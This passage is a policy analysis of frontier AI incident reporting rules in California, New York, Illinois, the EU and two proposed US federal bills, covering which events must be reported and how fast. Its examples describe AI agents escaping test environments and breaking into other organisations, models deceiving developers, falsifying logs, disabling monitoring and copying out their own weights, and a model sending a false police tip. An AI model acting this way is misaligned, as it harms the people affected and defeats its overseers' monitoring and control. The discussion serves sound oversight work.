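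New York's AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will recommend updates in yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency will do so from 2029. New York's office can also make rules to implement the state's law. The law's examples of such rules concern additional information that developers might report, and the office probably can't change a compute figure that the legislature wrote into the definition. The European Commission has more freedom because it can amend the EU's thresholds through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by an existing law.

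At the state level, recommending changes to the legislature may be enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that California passes hundreds of bills a year and could well update the law when needed. Congress can take years even when most members agree, so the advocacy group wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers are covered. However, an agency with this power could extend the law to companies Congress meant to leave alone, or quietly exempt ones it meant to include. Congress could limit this risk by setting a range within which the agency may adjust coverage.

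The same problem grows as more states legislate, because each legislature that writes a number into its statute has to remember to update it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI.

### Exempting smaller firms

California's legislature sensibly wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A company with thirty employees may have nobody to spare for writing a safety framework and revising it every year, while a company with thousands will barely notice the cost. Heavy paperwork can therefore protect the biggest developers from competition. Legislators evidently accepted this argument, because they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was under discussion.

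But the argument is about small companies behind the frontier, and Company A, though small, is at the frontier. Its model is as dangerous as an equally capable model from a larger company. It may be more dangerous, since a small company probably has fewer people working on security and monitoring. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

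The cost of reporting also depends on what the law requires. A safety framework costs money every year, but an incident report costs nothing unless an incident occurs, and even then California's form requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. So the case for exempting small firms is much stronger for frameworks than for incident reports.

The states partly accept this distinction, since they require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they weaken the requirement by penalising only large developers that fail to report. Company A could afford a penalty that rises with revenue, and the penalty would still give it a reason to report.

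## Which events must be reported

A law's event threshold determines which events the developers it covers must report. Every threshold settles five things, even if lawmakers did not consider each one: the type of event, how severe it must be, how large a part the model must have played in causing it, how sure the developer must be, and the stage of the model's life at which it must occur.

In the invented example, a coding agent slipped out of a rented test network and read a payroll company's files. The type of event is unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, which a law concerned only with weapons and injuries would not cover. The severity is low, since the agent read a few files and stopped. The agent acted by itself, but it needed a badly configured gateway and a careless password, so if a law required the model to be the sole cause, the developer could avoid reporting by blaming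 the gateway. The evidence on the first morning might be one odd login, which proves nothing. The agent was still in testing, so a law limited to released models would not cover the event.

An event has to pass all five tests before anyone must report it. So a law that lists many types of event can still produce very few reports if it only requires reporting when someone has died.

### California's critical safety incidents

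Under the enacted text of SB 53, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of these counts as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
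- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Catastrophic risk, as defined earlier, requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model itself must also do something dangerous in that incident, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

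This makes the severity test very uneven. A developer must report a model that escapes its control and causes a broken arm, but probably doesn't have to report one that escapes and causes $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer.

The clause on catastrophic risk is ambiguous. On the most natural reading, a risk of killing more than 50 people materialises only when more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury. On a looser reading, the clause would also cover a chemical attack that could have killed hundreds but injured only three. A company that would rather not report has a reason to prefer the first reading.

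The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies only if the model deceives its own developer, so lying to a customer isn't enough. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so the clause can still apply if a model falsifies its logs during a test of its hacking skills. The developer then has to judge whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased risk, and it has plenty of room to decide that it doesn't.

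None of the clauses is limited to released models, and California's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. There is some doubt about whether the clauses cover models still in training, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" past the compute threshold, and a model early in its training run hasn't reached it. But the harm requirement excludes far more events than the stage of development does, because models in training or testing rarely injure anyone.

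### How the list became narrower

Previous versions of SB 53 would have produced earlier warnings. In July 2025, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave the theft of sensitive technical details as an example of an incident companies would have to report. By the committee's hearing on September 11, legislators had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", which the committee's analysis lists among the changes made to address opposition. The analysis doesn't name the categories, but they almost certainly include the one covering model weights.

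There was a reasonable case for narrowing that clause a little, because "unauthorized access" to weights alone could cover an engineer who opens a file with the wrong permissions. Legislators could have fixed this by requiring that someone copy the weights out of the company or tamper with them. They required an injury instead, so the clause requires a report only after someone has been hurt, which is too late for an early warning.

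Other changes to the bill broadened the definition of catastrophic risk in one respect and narrowed it in another. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the final figure of 50 is stricter on developers. The earlier version also counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law counts only damage from a single incident. If an unsupervised agent stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 200 incidents, each far below the threshold.

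### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois adopted California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, which aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to the other two states' definitions.

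The states differ mainly in how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before it has to report. California's duty begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets this as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely happened, and recounts how New York legislators persuaded Hochul to accept a lower standard. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer must report once it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's text uses reasonable belief as its only standard.

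Suppose an agent escapes its operators' control and changes the settings on a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies that night. The logs contain evidence of a connection, but not proof. In New York and Illinois, that evidence may be enough to require a report. In California, the developer can argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it finishes investigating, which could take months.

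An earlier New York State Senate draft was much broader than the state's final law. It required developers to report "safety incidents", which included theft of a model's weights, unauthorised use of a model, critical failure of its controls, and a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". An incident did not have to injure anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

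The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers both safety and rights. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that most reporting systems in other industries don't cover both, and it considers the EU definition somewhat ambiguous.

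The EU's severity threshold for misuse by people is much lower than California's. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and one patient dies, the EU definition probably covers it, because the model indirectly led to a death. California's definition probably doesn't, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model, which did what the criminal asked.

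The EU's Code of Practice covers more than the outcomes listed in the Act. It groups reportable events by deadline, and one group is serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights and a model copying out its own weights. It also covers events in which the developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. Whether events before release must be reported is less clear, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while developers are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life under the Code.

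### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose a thief breaks into a developer's storage over a holiday weekend and copies the complete weights of its newest model. The developer finds out on Tuesday. The company is large enough for every law to cover it, sells access to the model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been harmed.

Governments and other developers would badly want to know about the theft of a model, because the thief can run it without monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A security agency could look for the stolen copy, and rival developers could check whether their own storage has the same weakness.

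| Rule | Is a report due? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | The theft must be one that "results in death or bodily injury" |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | No | The same words |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | No | The same words |
| EU AI Act, definition of serious incident | Probably not | The incident must lead to a listed harm, and "serious harm to property" is the only likely candidate |
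| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Serious cybersecurity breaches include the exfiltration (copying out) of model weights |
| Earlier RAISE Act draft, never in force | Yes, if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | "Theft" of the model weights |

The state laws don't appear to cover the theft in any other way. A catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something dangerous, and here a person copied a file. Although California counts intangible property and the weights might be worth billions of dollars, the developer still has the original, and any fall in the company's value is a loss of equity rather than property. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois doesn't cover the theft either, because the theft gives no reason to believe an injury occurred.

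All three states have a faster rule for imminent danger, but it applies only when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury, so the event must already be a critical safety incident. Read literally, the rule wouldn't require the developer to warn anyone even if it learned that the thieves planned to use the model against a hospital the next day. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and other laws might still require a warning.

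The answer depends on who took the weights. If the model switched off its developer's monitoring, hid this and copied its own weights to an outside server, the deception clause would probably apply in all three states. But an agency looking for a dangerous model on an unknown server needs to know that the weights were taken, no matter who took them.

Now suppose that six weeks after the theft, somebody uses the stolen copy to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient dies. Because the theft has now resulted in a death, the state laws require the developer to report it. But the developer may never find out that its model was involved, because it has no logs from a copy running on someone else's computers.

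### What near misses can teach

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It takes its figures on near misses from healthcare studies. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. Shojania and colleagues (2001) gave an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

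These figures differ widely. The hospital study implies between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one, or more than 80 for every one that caused major harm. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as harm and on how many harmless events people report. Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier AI, and the same paper claims only that near misses may be similarly valuable if AI incidents follow the same pattern.

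Still, even a modest ratio matters when harm is rare. Suppose a certain fault in AI agents causes harm once for every 300 near misses. If developers report only harm, there is about a 72% chance that officials will not have heard about the fault after it has occurred 100 times. If developers also report near misses, officials could hear about it the first time it occurs.

Investigators can also learn as much about the cause from a near miss as from an accident. The gateway in the payroll case had the same fault whether the agent read three files or deleted every employee's bank details. A single near miss may be more informative in AI than in a hospital, because thousands of customers use copies of the same model. But developers replace their models every few months, so some lessons will go out of date quickly.

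The evidence that acting on near misses prevents accidents is weaker. The paper cites Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke (1999) for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. This is plausible, but organisations that reduce their near misses may also be improving safety in other ways, so the effect of reporting is hard to isolate.

GovAI proposes mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These two proposals depend on each other. A law that covered testing but required reports only of injuries would produce hardly any reports from testing. Developers would also not have to report an agent that escapes from a test environment if the law covered near misses only after release.

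GovAI's examples include agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies, and an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Some of these incidents led to voluntary investigations, which produced concrete lessons for building safer systems but were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. A break-in already harms the company that suffers it, so GovAI's argument also supports a lower severity threshold. Currently, a developer can cause real damage to another business and remain below the states' thresholds.

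### The cost of reporting more

Requiring companies to report near misses could produce a very large number of reports. Suppose, for illustration, that one company's agents take 10 million actions a day and that one action in 100,000 goes beyond their instructions. That makes 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. At 20 minutes per report, the company would need about seven full-time employees to write them. Ten such companies would send an agency 365,000 reports a year, and the few that mattered would be very hard to find.

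Vague criteria make this worse, because almost any mistake by an agent "could have caused harm" if enough other things had gone wrong. Under the earlier New York draft, for example, an agent that opened a web page nobody asked for was acting other than at the request of a user, so whether the event had to be reported depended on whether it was evidence of increased risk. A cautious company would report thousands of these events while a less cautious one would report none.

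Companies can also use unclear rules to avoid reporting. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, America's road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified.

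A clear rule can also fail if it makes the wrong exception. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Kesari (2023), whose findings the paper summarises, found that companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Similarly, a developer can apply California's injury requirement honestly and still not report a very dangerous theft.

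The way to deal with vagueness is to define near misses by facts that an engineer can check. For example, a law could require a report when:

- somebody copies a frontier model's weights out of the developer's systems without permission
- an agent gains access to a computer outside the environment its operators assigned to it
- a model disables or falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it
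- a safeguard that the developer relied on in its risk assessment stops working for more than a day.

Applying this list doesn't require anyone to estimate what might have happened, but its terms would need to be more precise. For example, an agent that loads a public website has, in a sense, reached an outside computer, so the law would have to specify access that the computer's owner hadn't authorised. Lawyers and engineers can settle questions like that in advance, whereas arguments about whether a harmless event could have become a disaster can go on indefinitely.

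A list like this also limits the burden on companies, because most of their agents' mistakes would fall outside it. But companies may monitor their models less if they must report what they find. As with testing, the remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting.

### Putting a price on a report

A simple calculation can help decide whether a kind of event is worth reporting. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose an anomaly has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first sign of a failure that would cost $100 million, and early notice would prevent a tenth of that damage. The expected benefit of reporting it is:

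1/1,000 × $100,000,000 × 1/10 = $10,000

It is therefore worth spending up to $10,000 on writing and reviewing the report, so even a small chance of disaster can justify several days of skilled work.

The calculation assumes that somebody reads the report and acts on it. If the agency has so many reports that it reads only one in four, the expected benefit falls to $2,500. Each extra report also makes the agency a little less likely to read the others, so a report that looks worthwhile by itself can do more harm than good when there are thousands like it.

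But the answer is only as reliable as the estimates, which are very poor for rare disasters. The report is worth $100 if the true chance of failure is 1 in 100,000, but $1 million if the chance is 1 in 100 and the failure would cost $1 billion. Experts could easily disagree by this much about an unusual login.

Experience doesn't narrow the range much, because a disaster that follows only one in a thousand anomalies will rarely appear in past cases. If developers have investigated 1,000 anomalies and none led to disaster, the chance that an anomaly leads to disaster could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or it could be one in a million. They would need about 3,000 harmless cases to be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1 in 1,000. By then they would probably be running different models, and the old cases might be of little use in assessing the new models.

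The harm from a failure is just as hard to estimate. When most failures are small and a few are enormous, the average harm depends almost entirely on the enormous ones, which may not have happened yet. The share of harm that early notice would prevent is also a guess, since nobody sees the disasters that a warning stopped. The company that would have to write the report is usually the one making these guesses.

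### Mandatory and voluntary tiers

Many industries require companies to report only severe events, and let companies or their staff report less serious ones voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended a system for AI that combines mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from citizens.

With two tiers, lawmakers only have to decide which kinds of event are serious enough for mandatory reporting. They can do this without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Mistakes also do less harm. If lawmakers wrongly leave a dangerous kind of event in the voluntary tier, some reports of it may still arrive, providing evidence for moving it to the mandatory tier.

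Mandatory reporting has worked reasonably well in other fields. Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim (2015) estimated that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main American database of problems with drugs and medical devices, come from manufacturers with a legal duty to report. Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it discouraged careless practices.

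Voluntary reporting has a more mixed record. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source did. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 railway companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives reasons to doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

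This is a good reason to require reports of some near misses rather than leave them all to the voluntary tier. The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about this less than they appear to. The Forum mainly wants narrow and precise triggers, and a law can describe a few very dangerous near misses that way. The states' deception clause already shows that legislators are willing to require a report before anyone gets hurt.

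Whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary should depend on how bad the event could plausibly have been, with a short list of checkable facts used as a proxy. Reporting stolen weights would then be mandatory even if nobody had misused them, while reporting that an engineer had opened a file with the wrong permissions would be voluntary.

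## How quickly reports must arrive

A duty to report stolen weights does little good if the report arrives after the thief has used them. Three delays come between an event and its report. First, the developer has to detect the event, which happens when someone at the company sees evidence that something happened. Then it has to recognise that the event is reportable, by working out that its own model was involved and that the event meets the law's definition. Finally, it has to write the report, get managers and lawyers to approve it, and file it.

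The three delays have different causes. Detection is slow when nobody reads the logs or when the company keeps too few of them. Recognition is slow when the engineer who saw an odd login doesn't know the law and nobody has told the lawyers about it. Filing is slow mainly because of internal approvals, and most legal deadlines limit only this delay.

Suppose an engineer notices an odd login 20 days after the coding agent read the payroll company's files. On day 26 the AI company has good evidence that its agent was responsible. It finishes investigating and confirms this on day 50, then files a report on day 53. If the law allows 72 hours from confirmation, the company has complied, yet officials learn of the break-in more than seven weeks after it happened.

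### When the clock starts

A reporting clock can start when the event occurs, when the developer discovers it, when the developer has reason to believe it happened, or when the developer confirms it. In the payroll case, these starting points produce very different deadlines:

| Starting point | Clock starts | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 15 |
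| Discovery, if it means the first evidence | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 35 |
| Reasonable belief | Day 26 | Day 29 | Day 41 |
| Confirmed determination | Day 50 | Day 53 | Day 65 |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. If confirmation comes 30 days after the first evidence, a 15-day deadline counted from the first evidence falls 18 days earlier than a 72-hour deadline counted from confirmation.

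Only a clock that starts when the event occurs limits all three delays. But it's unfair to a company that could not have known about the event, and in the payroll case both deadlines would have passed before anyone noticed the login. A clock that starts when the company confirms the event is too lenient, because the company can postpone the deadline by taking longer to investigate.

According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law's reporting section, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but doesn't define "discovering." Discovery could mean first seeing evidence of the event, or knowing that the event meets every part of the legal definition. In the payroll example, the first reading gives day 35 and the second gives day 65. The law also leaves open whose knowledge counts. An engineer may know about the login weeks before anyone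 with authority to file a report does.

People who work on these laws also misstate when the deadlines start. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote at the top of its SB 53 analysis that reports were due within 15 days "of the incident", then correctly wrote "of discovering" a few pages later. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's sponsor in the state House, told the local radio station Cities 92.9 that developers must report incidents within 72 hours "of them occurring", but the law counts from reasonable belief. A legislator who thinks the deadline runs from the incident itself will expect much earlier reports than the law guarantees.

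American health privacy law defines discovery well. Under the federal breach notification rule for medical records (45 CFR 164.404), an organisation discovers a breach on the first day it knows about it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". Knowledge held by any employee or agent counts, unless that person committed the breach. An organisation therefore can't delay the deadline by not telling its lawyers or by not looking for breaches. California could adopt nearly the same wording, though regulators would have to decide what reasonable diligence means for a company whose AI agents produce millions of log entries a day.

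The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) uses "or" to join the state's two starting points for the deadline, a determination and a reasonable belief. A developer that misses the earlier deadline could argue that it needs to meet only one. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the second clause with almost no effect, but Illinois avoids it by using only the reasonable belief test.

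In both states, the clock can start once the developer has learned facts that would support a belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. The deadline therefore covers much of the delay between learning the facts and recognizing the incident, but none of the delay before the developer learns them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets reporting deadlines that run from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a hospital's systems fail on Monday and the failure is widely reported, but the developer first suspects its model on Friday, the deadline runs from Friday. This is sensible, because thousands of events happen every week that a developer has no reason to connect with its model. But it means that attribution, which can be the slowest part of an investigation, happens largely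 before the deadline starts to run. The Code limits this problem by covering cases where the developer suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood", so the deadline can start to run before the developer has proof.

### Deadlines for AI incidents

The main AI rules and the two federal bills compare as follows:

| Rule | First report due | Clock starts when the developer | Imminent danger | Later reports | Status |
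|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | 24 hours | Optional | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | 24 hours | Optional | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | 24 hours | Optional | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
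| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | No separate deadline | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary way of complying with the AI Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event occurred | Faster, on terms the Commerce Department would set | Compulsory when material information emerges | House bill, introduced June 25, 2026 |
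| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | 24 hours | Amendments "as necessary" | House bill, in committee in September 2026 |

California legislated first and gave developers 15 days to report, while New York gave them 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this gap among the main differences between the two laws. Illinois also chose 72 hours in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

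The states' 24-hour rules cover only critical safety incidents that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Within 24 hours of discovering the danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports. This warns people who can act, but the state's AI specialists may hear about the event days later.

The EU Code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first two deadlines are probably shorter than the one for a death because quick notice can still limit the damage from a failing power grid or stolen model weights, while a death can't be undone. But a death may be the first of several. A developer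 with evidence that its model is giving many people the same lethal advice should not take ten days to report it, and the Code has no general 24-hour rule for such cases.

### The two federal bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers seven days to report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reported the bill's introduction on June 25. The Commerce Department could shorten the seven-day deadline and would have to set a faster one for any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. This trigger for faster reporting is broader than the states' because it covers ongoing harm and isn't limited to physical injury.

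The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others, would give developers 72 hours to report to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the House had also referred it to the science committee. Obernolte's office says the bill would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. If it displaced California's reporting requirements, the deadline there would drop from 15 days to 72 hours.

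Reporting deadlines would not take effect as soon as either bill became law. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to set up a reporting mechanism, and Moran's bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which developers and models the bill covers.

Both bills treat each day of a violation as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could bring fines of up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and up to $60 million under Moran's bill. Such penalties give companies a strong incentive both to file promptly and to argue that the reporting period started late.

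The seven-day bill could also leave developers filing separately under state and federal deadlines. California and New York let their officials accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The bill would probably pass the timing part of California's test, because seven days is stricter than the state's 15, but it would have trouble passing in New York, where the deadline is three days.

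A report under Moran's bill includes the date, or approximate period, when the developer discovered the information. The state forms record the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, and the same is true of reports under the FRONTIER Act unless the under secretary adds a question. An official who receives a report in October about an event in June therefore can't tell from the form whether the developer is two days late or three months late. Adding a line for the discovery date would fix this.

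### Deadlines in other fields

American nuclear plants have some of the shortest reporting deadlines anywhere. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing rules (10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73), a plant's operator must notify the commission within one hour of declaring an emergency. The operator must report less urgent events within four or eight hours of their occurrence, depending on the type, and submit a detailed written report on many events within 60 days of discovering them.

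A nuclear plant can meet a reporting deadline that runs from the moment an event occurs because staff watch the control room day and night, and instruments record when a pump fails. Few AI developers watch their agents that closely. The comparison is a better argument for requiring the monitoring that makes a four-hour deadline possible than for imposing that deadline on AI developers.

Data protection is a closer comparison, because a company investigating a data breach also starts with confusing logs. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If it notifies the regulator later, it must explain the delay. It can provide the information in phases if it doesn't have everything yet.

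The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to write reporting rules for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The rules must require companies to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Companies must also send updates promptly when substantial new or different information emerges. New York and Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline, with nearly the same starting point.

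The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule sets a later starting point for its deadline. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. To stop companies from stalling, the rule requires them to make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. California has no such requirement, though a developer there can argue for a similarly late starting point.

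The securities rule concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so a listed AI developer might have to disclose the theft of its weights, but probably not a break-in its agent carried out elsewhere. This will matter more if Anthropic, which filed for a public offering in October 2026, becomes a listed company.

These rules show that 72 hours is a workable deadline for a first notice, since organisations in Europe have worked under it since 2018, but they don't show that first notices are accurate. An AI developer may find it harder than a hacked bank to identify what happened, because it has to explain a model's behaviour as well as trace a connection. That difficulty justifies asking for less in the first report, but is a weak reason to delay it by another twelve days.

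### How staged reporting works

A single deadline forces a choice between an early report with gaps and a complete report that arrives too late. Staged reporting avoids this by giving each kind of information its own deadline. The EU Code has the most developed version among the AI rules. The payroll case illustrates it, assuming the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

1. The agent breaks in on March 1. An engineer notices an odd login on March 21, and on March 27 the company has good reason to suspect its agent. The five-day clock starts.
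2. The company files an initial report by April 1. It gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, what the company is doing about it, and what it recommends that the authorities do.
3. The incident remains unresolved, so the company files updates by April 29 and May 27.
4. On June 10 the company finishes fixing the gateway and changing how it supervises agents. The incident now counts as resolved.
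5. The company files its final report by August 9, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it found while monitoring the model.

The initial report can leave out the root-cause analysis, including which inputs and failed safeguards led the model to act as it did. It can also leave out patterns such as earlier near misses. If the company lacks any of the other information, the report has to say so. This is useful because an official can treat "we don't know yet how many files the agent read" very differently from a report that doesn't mention the number of files.

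The chain of events, one item on the initial list, is hard to establish quickly. In the payroll case it involves a badly configured gateway and a password in a public repository, and finding those two facts is most of the investigation. The Code requires developers to report only to the best of their knowledge, so the company can write that the agent got out by an unknown route. Even that could lead the second developer, which is about to rent the same kind of network, to postpone its tests.

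The deadline for the final report runs from resolution, which under the Code means that the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the risk. The developer decides when it has done this, and the Code sets no deadline for doing it. A slow company could file updates every four weeks for years and never have to submit a final report. A regulator could limit this by requiring an interim finding on the cause after, say, 90 days, even if the corrective measures aren't finished.

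Four weeks is also a long gap if the company learns something important the day after filing. Moran's bill handles this better because developers would have to send supplements as material information emerges. But it sets no regular interval, so an official who received nothing would not know whether anything had changed. A rule could easily require both prompt supplements and monthly updates.

The three state laws go partway toward a staged system. They allow a developer to amend its initial report if it learns more, but they don't require it to. A company could report a stolen laptop, learn a week later that an agent was responsible, and leave the first report uncorrected. The state would have received the report quickly but acted on the wrong facts. The company's silence might still break another rule, depending on what it said and what it knew.

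California's 15-day deadline is also too long for its form, which requires so little information that an engineer could complete it within an hour. The extra time mainly helps a company decide whether the event must be reported. If updates were compulsory, the company could report a suspected incident within 72 hours and make that decision later.

Some early reports will turn out to be wrong. Nuclear operators can retract a notification if they find that the event wasn't reportable, and AI rules should let developers do the same. Otherwise a careful company will wait to report until its investigation has made it certain, since a mistaken report could embarrass it permanently.

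Staging creates more documents, four in the payroll case, and the agency needs to know which is the latest. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect a reporting template to have a field marking each report as initial, intermediate or final. The Code also lets a developer add similar incidents within the reporting period to the report on the first one, which helps when a faulty agent makes the same mistake twenty times in a week.

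### How long reports took in 2026

Incidents from 2026 show how long these delays can be. The table has one column for notice to victims and governments, because telling a victim that was a public body also meant telling a government. A dash means the accounts used here don't give a date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told the affected body or a government | When it told the public |
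|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | — |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April | — | — | July 30 |
| Anthropic model submits 20 visa forms | May and August | — | By October | October |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October |
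| Google incident | May | — | — | Confirmed in September |

In the Australian case, the agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program, and to three other systems, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing *The Guardian*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said citizens' personal data did not appear to have been taken. OpenAI told the government on September 10, 84 days after the event, although UA.News puts the notice in "mid-September".

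OpenAI learned of the access in August, so detection took between 44 and 74 days. Recognition and filing took the other 10 to 40. Suppose a law had covered the event and its clock had started the moment OpenAI learned of it. A company that used all the time allowed would have saved:

- 7 to 37 days under a 72-hour deadline
- 5 to 35 days under the EU Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches
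- 3 to 33 days under Moran's seven-day deadline
- up to 25 days under California's 15-day deadline, or nothing at all if OpenAI learned of the access after August 26.

Even under the 72-hour deadline, the strictest in the table of AI rules, Australia would have waited between 47 and 77 days, because the deadline would not have shortened the longest part of the delay.

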